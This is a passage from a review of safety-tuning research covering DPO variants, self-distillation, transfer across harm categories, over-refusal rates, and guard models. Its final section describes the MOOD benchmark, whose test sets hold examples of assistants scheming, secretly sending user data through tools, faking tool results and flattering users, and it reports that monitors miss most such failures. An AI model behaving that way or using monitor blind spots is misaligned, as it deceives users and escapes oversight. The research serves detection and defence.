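With $\gamma$ at 0.9, nine tenths of the weight supports the original label. If $\gamma$ drops below a half, the pair in effect changes direction. (The paper's own formula has the two weights the other way round, which would train the model towards the less safe response.)

Llama-2-7B was trained and then tested on the three prompt sets described earlier, with two guard models as judges. The average harmful response rate was 28.0% after SFT, 25.7% after DPO on the stored comparisons, 21.4% with re-ranking and 17.1% with online DPO. Relative to DPO on the stored comparisons, re-ranking lowered the rate half as much as online DPO did. Re-ranking took about twice as much computation as SFT, while online DPO took 688 times as much as SFT.

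Most of that benefit probably came from the new comparisons. When Deng and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on pairs built with their judge, the rate fell to 22.8%, so re-ranking during training accounts for only another 1.4 points. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the full method scored 24.6%, barely better than the 25.0% for SFT alone. Results also differed more between the guard models used as judges than between training methods. For the online model's responses to Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, the harmful response rate was 6.9% according to one guard model and 26.6% according to the other.

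### Refusals in the model's own words

In 2026 several groups applied a similar idea to reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often make these models safer by SFT on refusals and reasoning from a stronger "teacher" model. The tuned models tend to do worse at mathematics and science, a decline researchers call the safety tax. The 2026 experiments don't use preference comparisons, so they can't explain DPO's failures, but they do test whether the source of the training responses matters.

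Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a mathematical reason to think it does. Suppose a filter accepts only safe responses. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it accepts a response from the original model, and let $p^+$ be the original model's distribution of responses restricted to the accepted ones. Then for any distribution $r$ of safe responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

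The left side measures how far the training responses are from what the model would write. The first term on the right is the minimum distance needed for safety, about 3.0 if the model gives a safe response to a prompt 5% of the time. The second term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$, so a teacher with a different style adds distance that safety doesn't require. Lee and colleagues point out that this distance alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs.

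Their method only approximates the ideal, because a model that rarely refuses would yield few examples. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, keep the responses that a guard model accepts, and then train the model to give those responses without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they sample responses normally.

One experiment compared training a model on its own responses with training it on SafeChain, a dataset of a 70-billion-parameter teacher's responses to the same prompts. Qwen3-1.7B's average harmful response rate on three benchmarks was 46.6% before safety tuning, 49.6% after training on the teacher's responses and 22.5% after training on its own. Its average reasoning accuracy was 64.9% before tuning, 60.9% with the teacher's responses and 64.4% with its own. Training on STAR-1, a smaller and more carefully filtered teacher dataset, reduced harmful responses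 to 30.6% and left reasoning accuracy at 65.0%, so a teacher's data need not damage reasoning. However, the STAR-1 model refused 10.8% of harmless prompts on one test, compared with 2.0% for the self-trained model.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the content of the teacher model's responses and change only the wording. The model they want to make safer first restates each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. If the new version is too long or turns into commentary on the task, they use the original. They tested this with three datasets on s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model.

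| Dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety tuning, the model scored 57.8% for reasoning and 38.3% for safety. Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning performance for two datasets but little for STAR-1. In another test, the researchers used 600 examples throughout and raised the rewritten share from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, so the original wording is a likely cause of the lost reasoning performance. But DirectRefusal's original reasoning follows a short, fixed pattern, so rewriting may also help by making the examples more varied.

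The loss of safety on DirectRefusal came mostly from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, where the safety rate fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while the rates on the two other benchmarks in the average stayed at 99% or higher. Rewriting can therefore have little effect on a model's safety on plain harmful requests and still weaken it against disguised ones.

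Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, asked whether the model's stored responses stay close enough to what it would currently write, since training changes the model. Their alternative uses two copies of the model. A frozen copy receives each harmful prompt with an instruction to refuse, while the copy in training receives only the prompt and writes a response. At every token of that response, training moves this copy's probabilities towards the frozen copy's. For harmless prompts, the frozen copy receives an instruction to be helpful instead. The researchers found that the two copies' probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, where a response usually becomes a refusal or an answer.

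Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on SafeChain's prompts in all three ways. Averaged over the five, the results were:

| Training responses | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Teacher's | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Model's own, stored | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| Model's own, written during training | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

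Harmful responses fell most when training switched from the teacher's responses to the model's own. But over-refusal rose sixfold at the same step, which suggests that the self-generated data also contained firmer refusals. The last two rows differ in training method as well as in the freshness of the responses, since SFT imitates a whole response while the newer method corrects individual word choices.

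Some results differed from these averages. For Qwen3-8B, the teacher's responses raised the harmful response rate from 27.3% to 34.0%, and the stored responses gave a slightly lower rate than the fresh ones (1.1% against 1.9%). When an attacker forced the response to begin with an unsafe phrase, fresh responses gave better protection than stored ones in all five models. But against PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's answers, fresh responses gave worse protection in three of the five.

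Two other studies instead found less over-refusal with self-generated data. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. In a typical over-refusal, a model would not say whether "Shoot!!" is a safe thing to write under a picture of a basketball game. They trained LLaVA-CoT on 4,055 inputs, once with a teacher's responses and once with the model's own, in which the reasoning and the final answer had been separately guided towards safety. Over-refusal was 71.7% with the teacher's responses and 55.9% with the model's own, and the success rate of attacks fell from 2.8% to 1.7%. For a second model, R1-OneVision, over-refusal was 69.5% with the teacher's responses and 58.7% with its own, but attacks succeeded twice as often with its own (2.6% against 1.3%). The guidance was essential, since training LLaVA-CoT on its own unguided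 responses lowered the attack success rate only from 58.1% to 51.4%.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and compared training sets that differed almost entirely in the responses to harmless prompts. When they trained only on refusals, their safest version gave harmful responses to 0.14% of prompts on three general benchmarks, down from 26.26%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. They then added about 5,000 harmless prompts to a simpler version. Over-refusal was 15.2% when the responses to these prompts came from SafeChain's teacher and 5.2% when they came from the model itself, with a modest rise in harmful responses. The prompts were almost identical, but only the model's own responses had been checked for unwanted refusals, so the lower over-refusal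 may not be due only to which model wrote them.

The results on over-refusal probably differ because the teachers differed in strictness. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, models trained on the teacher's responses still complied with about 41% of harmful prompts, and a model that rarely refuses anything will rarely refuse harmless prompts. In the study by Yousaf and colleagues, training on the teacher's data pushed attack success below 3% but also led to refusals of most harmless test prompts. Whether training a model on its own words reduces over-refusal therefore depends a good deal on the teacher data used for comparison.

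### From SafeRLHF to HH-RLHF

Early experiments on prompt shift, such as Rafailov and colleagues' test on news articles, used summaries. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to safety and helpfulness in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, after removing the pairs whose responses had the same safety label, and tested it on HH-RLHF. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the responses, and the response with the higher score won.

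The best DPO model won 77.1% of the time against the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, but only 60.7% of the time against the SFT model from which it started. Only the second figure isolates what DPO added. The preferred responses came from Anthropic's models of 2022, and Phi-3 Medium could probably beat many of them before DPO. If a single strength score per model explained both results, the SFT model would win about 69% of the time against the same responses. (As the results for Alpaca1 showed, single strength scores can be badly off, so this is only a rough guide.)

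Comparing methods against a shared baseline can also hide differences between them. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with PPO and with DPO, and used GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 57% of the time and DPO beat them 55% of the time, but when the two methods were compared directly, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties.

Ahrabian and colleagues were mainly interested in how much the results depend on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and DPO's $\beta$. Papers often compare the best run of a new method with an older method at its default settings. A developer who can do only a few runs learns very little from such a comparison about what to expect. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore ran each method over a grid of settings and showed the whole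 distribution of results, using roughly 86,000 hours of GPU time.

The researchers compared DPO with two variants. Their own variant, LN-DPO, divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length so that long responses don't dominate. SimPO also corrects for length, but it drops the reference model and adds a fixed target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. At their best settings, the three methods had similar average scores, and DPO's responses beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. At the 75th percentile of each method's runs, that figure fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs produced no useful improvement over SFT, so a developer who chose DPO for its best result would quite likely get worse results than expected.

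Showing every run also corrects for SimPO's advantage of having more configurations to choose from. The grid had 24 combinations of SimPO's two settings, but only five values of DPO's one setting. The best of 24 will usually beat the best of five even if the methods are equally good. Comparing the full distributions avoids this bias, though the results still depend on which settings the researchers chose to try.

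The 77.1% is probably too high an estimate for new data. Ahrabian and colleagues chose both the SFT model and the best DPO run by their scores on the test set. This favours models that happen to suit HH-RLHF, even though it doesn't involve training on test prompts. A developer facing an unfamiliar kind of prompt would have no such test set for choosing models.

Their main results also don't include a score on SafeRLHF prompts held out from training. Without that score, readers can't calculate a generalisation gap, and a win rate of 77.1% could represent a large drop, no drop or a gain. They also don't describe the judge's training data. If the OpenAssistant reward model was trained on HH-RLHF comparisons, the test data was unlike the policies' training data but similar to the judge's. If it wasn't, the judge might also have been less reliable on this data. The experiment shows which methods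 are easier to tune for a different dataset, but not how much safety the models lost when tested on it.

### Four methods with scores on both sides

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, do report scores on both sides. They built on work by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who had found that reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT to new data but made responses less varied. Janiak and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions, then trained it on a mixture of instruction data and PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. As well as DPO and PPO, they tested KTO, ORPO and best-of-16 sampling. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference model. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 responses and PPO's reward model selects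 one.

The in-distribution test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the two shifted tests used prompts from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model answered at a temperature of 0.1 when it should have refused.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
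| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

On familiar prompts, the four preference-training methods are within 5.5 points of each other, and KTO looks a little safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor, the range across the four methods grows to almost 50 points, and KTO gives harmful answers to more than a third of the prompts while PPO gives almost none. A developer who saw only the results on familiar prompts could easily choose the wrong method.

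The researchers calculated generalisation gaps from a broader safety score, which also counts false refusals and other signs of harm. On BeaverTails the gap was 7.7 points for DPO, 9.2 for PPO, 17.7 for KTO and 20.9 for ORPO. On DataAdvisor it was zero for DPO and −4.6 for PPO, so PPO scored better on the shifted prompts than on the familiar ones. The size of the gap also depends on the quality being judged. On DataAdvisor, DPO had no gap for safety but a 34-point gap for "proactivity", which means offering a useful alternative along with a refusal. DataAdvisor's reference responses are especially detailed in offering such alternatives, which made them harder to match.

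All these gaps are harder to interpret because the reference responses came from different sources. Each score depends on whether the judge considers a response at least as good as a reference response. The PKU-SafeRLHF references came from the dataset, whereas Llama-3.1-70B wrote those for the other two sets and people then corrected them. The judge may prefer text from its own model, which would make the gaps look larger than they are. The choice of prompts probably also exaggerates the gaps. Janiak and colleagues kept only those PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts for which both stored responses were safe, and such prompts may well be easier to answer safely.

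Every method faced the same prompts and references, so neither problem explains the differences between methods, but the hyperparameters might explain some of them. Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, and chose it partly by watching false refusals on the evaluation set. With one run per method, a poor setting for KTO or ORPO would look like a weakness of the method.

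Best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model selects one of 16 SFT responses, separates the effect of the reward model from that of the training. At a temperature of 1, a single SFT response to a DataAdvisor prompt was harmful 91.3% of the time. If the 16 responses were independent, about 77% of prompts would have at least one acceptable response, but the selected response was harmful for 73.9% of prompts. Either the acceptable responses were concentrated on a few prompts, or the reward model often failed to choose them. PPO used the same reward model and reduced the rate to 2.0%, so the training must have made refusals common on prompts that the SFT model rarely refused.

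DPO's strong results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who got a safety rate of only 55.4% from DPO after SFT on general instructions. Janiak and colleagues started from a similar SFT model and also trained on stored responses from other models, so the response mismatch should have hurt their results too. But they kept only the safety comparisons that paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the same filter raised the safety rate of Xu and colleagues' DPO model to 95.8%. The explanation is not certain, because the models, datasets and judges differ, but this suggests that DPO's poor result in the earlier experiment was due at least as much to pairs that gave no clear signal about safety as to the response mismatch.

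## Experiments that keep some kinds of harm out of training

A dataset can be new to a model without containing a new kind of harm. Janiak and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and used BeaverTails for one of their shifted tests. But the same group built both datasets, and Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the two overlap substantially. Even prompts that appear in only one dataset may be about the same crimes as prompts in the other.

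To find out whether safety tuning extends to harms it never covered, a researcher has to keep a category of harm out of the tuning data and then test the tuned model on it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, explain why they didn't simply test existing products. Developers train safety systems on such large datasets that finding several kinds of failure missing from all of them would be a research project of its own. Developers would then probably add those failures to the next system's training data, and the test would soon be out of date.

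The excluded harms may still appear in the pretraining data. Feng and colleagues accept this, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly after pretraining. The experiments therefore test whether safety tuning extends to harms that were left out of the tuning but may have appeared in pretraining. They don't test whether it extends to harms that nobody has described.

### Training on cybercrime, testing on violence

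Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, split PKU-SafeRLHF by category. They trained two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on about 12,300 cybercrime comparisons, then tested them on new cybercrime prompts and on prompts about violence and physical harm. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, so researchers can check what it contains. Besides SFT, the study tried DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Karouzos et al. scored the responses with OpenAI's moderation classifier. The table gives some of the safety scores.

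| Model and training | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 38.4% | 32.9% | 5.5 |
| OLMo, untuned | 35.9% | 48.2% | −12.3 |
| OLMo, DPO on cybercrime | 55.2% | 58.1% | −2.9 |
| OLMo, KTO on cybercrime | 74.5% | 76.5% | −2.0 |

The models already had gaps between categories before safety tuning. Untuned Llama was 5.5 points safer on cybercrime than on violence, while untuned OLMo was 12.3 points safer on violence. Because neither model had been tuned yet, these gaps only show that violence was harder for Llama and cybercrime was harder for OLMo. A gap measured after tuning still includes this starting difference, along with any failure of the training to transfer.

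The raw gap between scores can overstate transfer, as it did for OLMo after DPO. DPO raised the model's cybercrime score by 19.3 points but its violence score by only 9.9, so about half of the improvement carried over to violence. The model still scored 2.9 points higher on violence than on cybercrime, which on its own would suggest perfect transfer. KTO raised the cybercrime score by 38.6 points and the violence score by 28.3, so almost three quarters of its improvement carried over.

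A small gap can also mean that training achieved little. GRPO, with a reward model trained on the cybercrime comparisons, scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. The gap is only 4.4 points, but the cybercrime score is at most eight points above either untuned model's. SFT on the cybercrime data gave violence scores of 39% to 42%, which is better than untuned Llama but worse than untuned OLMo. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violence. The GRPO result suggests that some of these models had hardly learned to refuse cybercrime requests either, which would be a simpler explanation.

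The comparisons may be the cause. The preferred response in PKU-SafeRLHF is the safer of two, but it can still be harmful. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from this dataset, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. A model that imitates such responses mostly learns to comply with harmful requests.

### Synthetic comparisons and what they cost

Karouzos and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling, which creates comparisons for the new category without human annotators. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three responses to each prompt about violence or physical harm, under an instruction to decline firmly and offer a safe alternative. Each of these became the preferred response in a comparison with the response already in the dataset. The smaller models then went through both SFT and preference training on the synthetic data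 alone.

Safety scores rose sharply. GRPO reached 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, up from 43.9% and 39.5% when its reward model was trained on the cybercrime comparisons. With Llama, every method except PPO scored above 99% on cybercrime and above 95% on violence.

These runs also test transfer in the opposite direction. The synthetic data covered only violence and physical harm, so cybercrime was the category missing from safety tuning, yet the models still responded safely to nearly all the cybercrime prompts. Safe behaviour can therefore carry over between these two kinds of harm, at least when the training responses are actually refusals. The reason the violence scores improved so much is less clear, because pseudo-labelling changed both the category and the quality of the preferred responses. Training on the teacher's refusals of cybercrime requests and testing on violence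 would separate the two effects.

The researchers did run that control for summaries, where the models trained on Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Llama's win rate on news against human-written summaries was 58.1% after DPO on the original Reddit comparisons, 62.9% after DPO on synthetic Reddit comparisons and 78.5% after DPO on synthetic news comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from training on news, and only a little from the teacher. Refusal may well be different, because refusals of different crimes look much alike, whereas a model has to see news summaries to learn their conventions.

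A model that refused every request would also score near 100%. Only a test on harmless prompts could rule out this explanation for a high score.

Pseudo-labelling went wrong in one case. After SFT on the teacher's responses, OLMo scored 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO on the synthetic comparisons lowered these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept them above 95%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can overwrite what SFT taught. This would fit the theory that DPO can make even a preferred response less likely. The synthetic comparisons may have contributed to the drop by treating every original response as rejected, even a safe one. The paper also gives two learning rates for DPO, one ten times the other, so overtraining is hard to rule out.

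The outputs also became less varied, though the researchers measured this only for summaries. They sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much the meanings differed, with zero for identical meanings. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit posts, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit comparisons and 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news comparisons. PPO and GRPO kept more variety when trained on synthetic data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries followed the same template, opening with "The article discusses" and going on to what the author argues or advises. The teacher's own rate was similar, compared with 0.2% for human-written summaries. The judge didn't penalise the template because it was given one summary at a time, and each read well enough. Stock refusals would matter less than stock summaries, but the experiment doesn't show whether the safety-tuned models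 developed them.

Pseudo-labelling also requires prompts of the new kind. It may not need many, since a tenth of the synthetic news data worked about as well as all of it for most methods. But a developer who has such prompts has already noticed the new harm, so the results provide little evidence about harms that no one foresaw.

### Harms that are rare in training

Kumar and colleagues studied a milder and probably more common problem, in which the training data contain only a few examples of a kind of harm. They first cleaned comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini label each response as safe or unsafe, and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

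| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Preferred response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

The result, which they named PiKacHHU, has 10,931 pairs, or 12% of the original data. The two datasets have opposite problems, as PKU-SafeRLHF often pairs two unsafe responses and HH-RLHF often pairs two safe ones. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the dataset marks "Sure, what's your question?" as better than a response that declines to give the address. Kumar and colleagues describe such cases as noise or inconsistency in the labels, but often the labels are reasonable judgments of something else, such as which response is more helpful or which is less harmful. Those judgments don't establish whether a response is acceptable, which is the information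 DPO needs.

The amount of data left after filtering also depends on whose safety labels the filter uses. Janiak and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to PKU-SafeRLHF using the dataset's own safety labels and kept 10,796 training examples.

#### Training from easy to hard

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether DPO would generalise better if it met easy comparisons before hard ones, an approach called curriculum learning. They measured difficulty separately for each model. The model first writes its own response $\hat y$ to a prompt, and a small text encoder turns this response and the two stored ones into vectors, written $e$. The score is

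$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_w})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_l})$$

A high score means the model's own response is already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one, so the pair is easy. The researchers sorted all pairs by this score and divided them into three stages. Within each stage, the pool of available pairs grows roughly with the square root of elapsed time, so the easiest half is available after a quarter of the stage and all pairs are available at the end. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model, as in the iterated DPO that Xu and colleagues tested, but here the stored responses stay the same.

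They compared this method, Staged-Competence, with standard DPO on three models. The test prompts came from three safety benchmarks (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI). The results below are averages over three training runs, and the harmful response rates are also averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Ranking accuracy, DPO | Ranking accuracy, staged | Harmful responses, untuned | Harmful responses, DPO | Harmful responses, staged |
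|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.9% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 83.6% | 85.3% | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

The in-distribution score is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out PiKacHHU pairs in which the model gives the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one. The staged method improved ranking accuracy by less than three points on every model, but it reduced harmful responses on the three benchmarks by an average of 13.6 points, from 23.5% to 9.9%. It also made the models more resistant to deliberate attacks, and they still refused almost no harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one to three points.

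Choosing a method by ranking accuracy could lead a developer to a less safe model. Curri-DPO, an older method, also trains in stages but shuffles the pairs within each stage. It had the highest ranking accuracy on Qwen, 89.2%, but the resulting model gave harmful responses to 34.1% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 13.3% for the staged method.

However, these figures can't be used to calculate a generalisation gap, because the in-distribution score measures ranking and the benchmark score measures writing. Part of the difference may be unrelated to the prompts being unfamiliar. Measuring the harmful response rate on held-out PiKacHHU prompts would settle this.

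#### Rare and common categories

To see how the test differed from the training data, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort every prompt into one of eleven categories of harm or "other." Seven categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

| | Standard DPO | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Rare categories | 29.7% | 7.5% |
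| Common categories | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks only | 24.2% | 3.8% |

With standard DPO, harmful responses were almost twice as frequent in the rare categories as in the common ones. If the test had contained rare and common categories in the same proportions as the training data, DPO's harmful response rate would have been about 18% instead of 22%.

Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts, and the staged method cut harmful responses in this category by more than 20 percentage points. Harmful responses fell by nearly the same proportion in rare categories (75%) as in common ones (73%), although Kumar and colleagues stress that the improvement was largest where training data were scarcest, which is true in percentage points. The method seems to reduce harmful responses in rare and common categories alike, with no special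 benefit for unfamiliar harms.

Rarity doesn't explain all the differences between categories either. Illegal activity made up 26% of the training prompts, but its harmful response rate was still 21.6% after DPO. Child sexual abuse made up less than 1%, and its rate was zero. Some categories were probably harder for the models from the start, as cybercrime and violence were in the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues. Measuring how much harder would require the untuned models' rates for each category.

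#### The starting models, the data and the judge

All these results come from "abliterated" models, which other developers had altered to remove their built-in safety behaviour. Kumar and colleagues chose these models so that they would have to learn safety from the new comparisons. But the original safety training probably covered malware, and a few comparisons might be enough to restore what the alteration suppressed. If so, the results overstate how well DPO extends to rare harms.

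The researchers repeated the experiment with the ordinary releases of the same models. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the harmful response rate was about 2.1% with standard DPO and 1.3% with the staged method. A developer who starts from a model with existing safety training can therefore expect a much smaller benefit than 13.6 points, at least on public benchmarks like these.

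For Llama, the choice of data mattered more than the order of training. Kumar and colleagues built a second training set from BeaverTails, leaving out every prompt that matched their existing data. It had 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as PiKacHHU, but only 4,617 different prompts. After standard DPO on this set, Llama gave harmful responses to 72.2% of the benchmark prompts, compared with 22.2% after PiKacHHU. The staged method lowered the 72.2% rate by only 6.6 points. The order mattered more for Qwen, whose rate fell from 58.5% to 23.2% with the staged method. These were single runs, but the difference for Llama is very large. The researchers think the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, and the models' ranking accuracy of 61% to 63% on held-out pairs supports this.

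The harmful response rates are probably too low. GPT-4o-mini, which was also used to clean the training data, judged the benchmark responses. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its judgments, half of them "safe" and half "unsafe", and disagreed with 14. In 13 of those, GPT-4o-mini had labelled an unsafe response safe. Kumar and colleagues call the underestimate mild, but 13% of the responses labelled safe in this sample were unsafe. If the same were true of all the benchmark responses, the average rates would be about 33% and 22% instead of 23.5% and 9.9%. The true rates for tuned models are probably lower than that, because part of the sample came from untuned models. The staged method would still be better, but its remaining failures could be considerably more common than reported.

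### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

Besides safety tuning, many developers use a guard model, which flags conversations that contain unsafe content. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution") and used it to test whether guard models detect kinds of failure missing from their training data.

The benchmark centers on a deliberately narrow training set. The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a language model write responses with different levels of harmful intent, and used a second model to label the results. This gave 85,164 conversations marked safe or unsafe. They added 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction-following from Tulu 3, a public dataset. Benchmark users may build a monitor using only these data and a pretrained model.

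The seven test sets contain failures that the researchers kept out of training. In four of them the prompts are unfamiliar:

- jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance by encoding it
- conversations in which an assistant pretends that a software tool exists or that a failed action succeeded
- conversations in which an assistant secretly uses a tool, for instance to email the user's data to someone else
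- programming requests that an assistant answers with insecure code

The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses. The first contains scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden malicious goal. The second contains extreme flattery, and the third contains "controlling" advice that subtly pushes users to harm themselves.

Feng and colleagues checked the separation by having a language model look for matches to a description of each failure in samples of the data. Between 93% and 100% of the test conversations matched their description. In the guard model's training set, matches were below 3% for every failure except controlling advice, where they were 7.8%. They attribute most of the training-set matches to mistakes by the auditing model. Still, controlling advice is the least clearly separated failure, and guard models also recognised it best.

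#### What out-of-distribution detectors add

A guard model gives each conversation a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Feng and colleagues set this threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would trigger a false alarm. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags.

They also added out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is instead of whether it is unsafe. One detector uses perplexity. A language model trained on the safe conversations reads a new one, and the detector's score is high if the model gave its words low probabilities. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance,

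$$d(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the guard model's internal activity at the last token of the conversation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of that activity over the safe training conversations. A departure from the mean counts for more in directions where safe conversations hardly vary. The combined monitor adds the two kinds of score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

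The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice didn't depend on the unfamiliar test sets. The recall figures below are for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
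| Pretended tools or results | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar test set. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the guard model caught 31% of failures, and adding both detectors raised this to 39%. The gain on unfamiliar sets was therefore slightly larger than the overall gain, but it started from a lower level.

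Neither average describes a typical test set well. The guard model caught most of the controlling advice but almost none of the insecure code or deceptive tool use, and the detectors barely changed these results. Some of the sets the guard model handled better may contain familiar kinds of harm as well as the new failure. In one flattery example, the assistant praises a user who claims to have murdered 13 people, which a guard model could flag for the violence alone. In another, the assistant flatters a user who asks about installing spark plugs, which gives a guard model much less to flag.

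The perplexity detector misses deceptive tool use because it averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long exchange hardly affect the score. The Mahalanobis detector did better on these sets, where the guard model's internal activity differed most from its activity on familiar conversations, but recall stayed below 10%. Taking the highest score from five guard models didn't help, because all five tended to make the same mistakes.

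#### More varied training data

Feng and colleagues tested whether adding other kinds of failure to the training data helps more than adding a detector. They trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven sets, then tested them on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37% to 82% on scheming and from 3% to 41% on secret tool use. It rose by only about six points on controlling advice, and was still only 2% on insecure code. Averaged over the seven sets, recall on the failure left out of training was about 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model and 39% with both detectors. The same ordering holds for all six models in the paper.

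Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deceptive tool use. To allow for that, the researchers also trained separate guard models on one additional set each, and counted a failure as caught if any of these models flagged it. A single guard model trained on six additional sets clearly beat this combination on scheming and secret tool use, but not on most of the others. They conclude that varied data alone is unreliable. But the comparison puts varied data at rather a disadvantage, because each separate model was allowed a false alarm rate of 1%. Together, six of them could raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model was held to 1%.

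#### False alarms on harmless text

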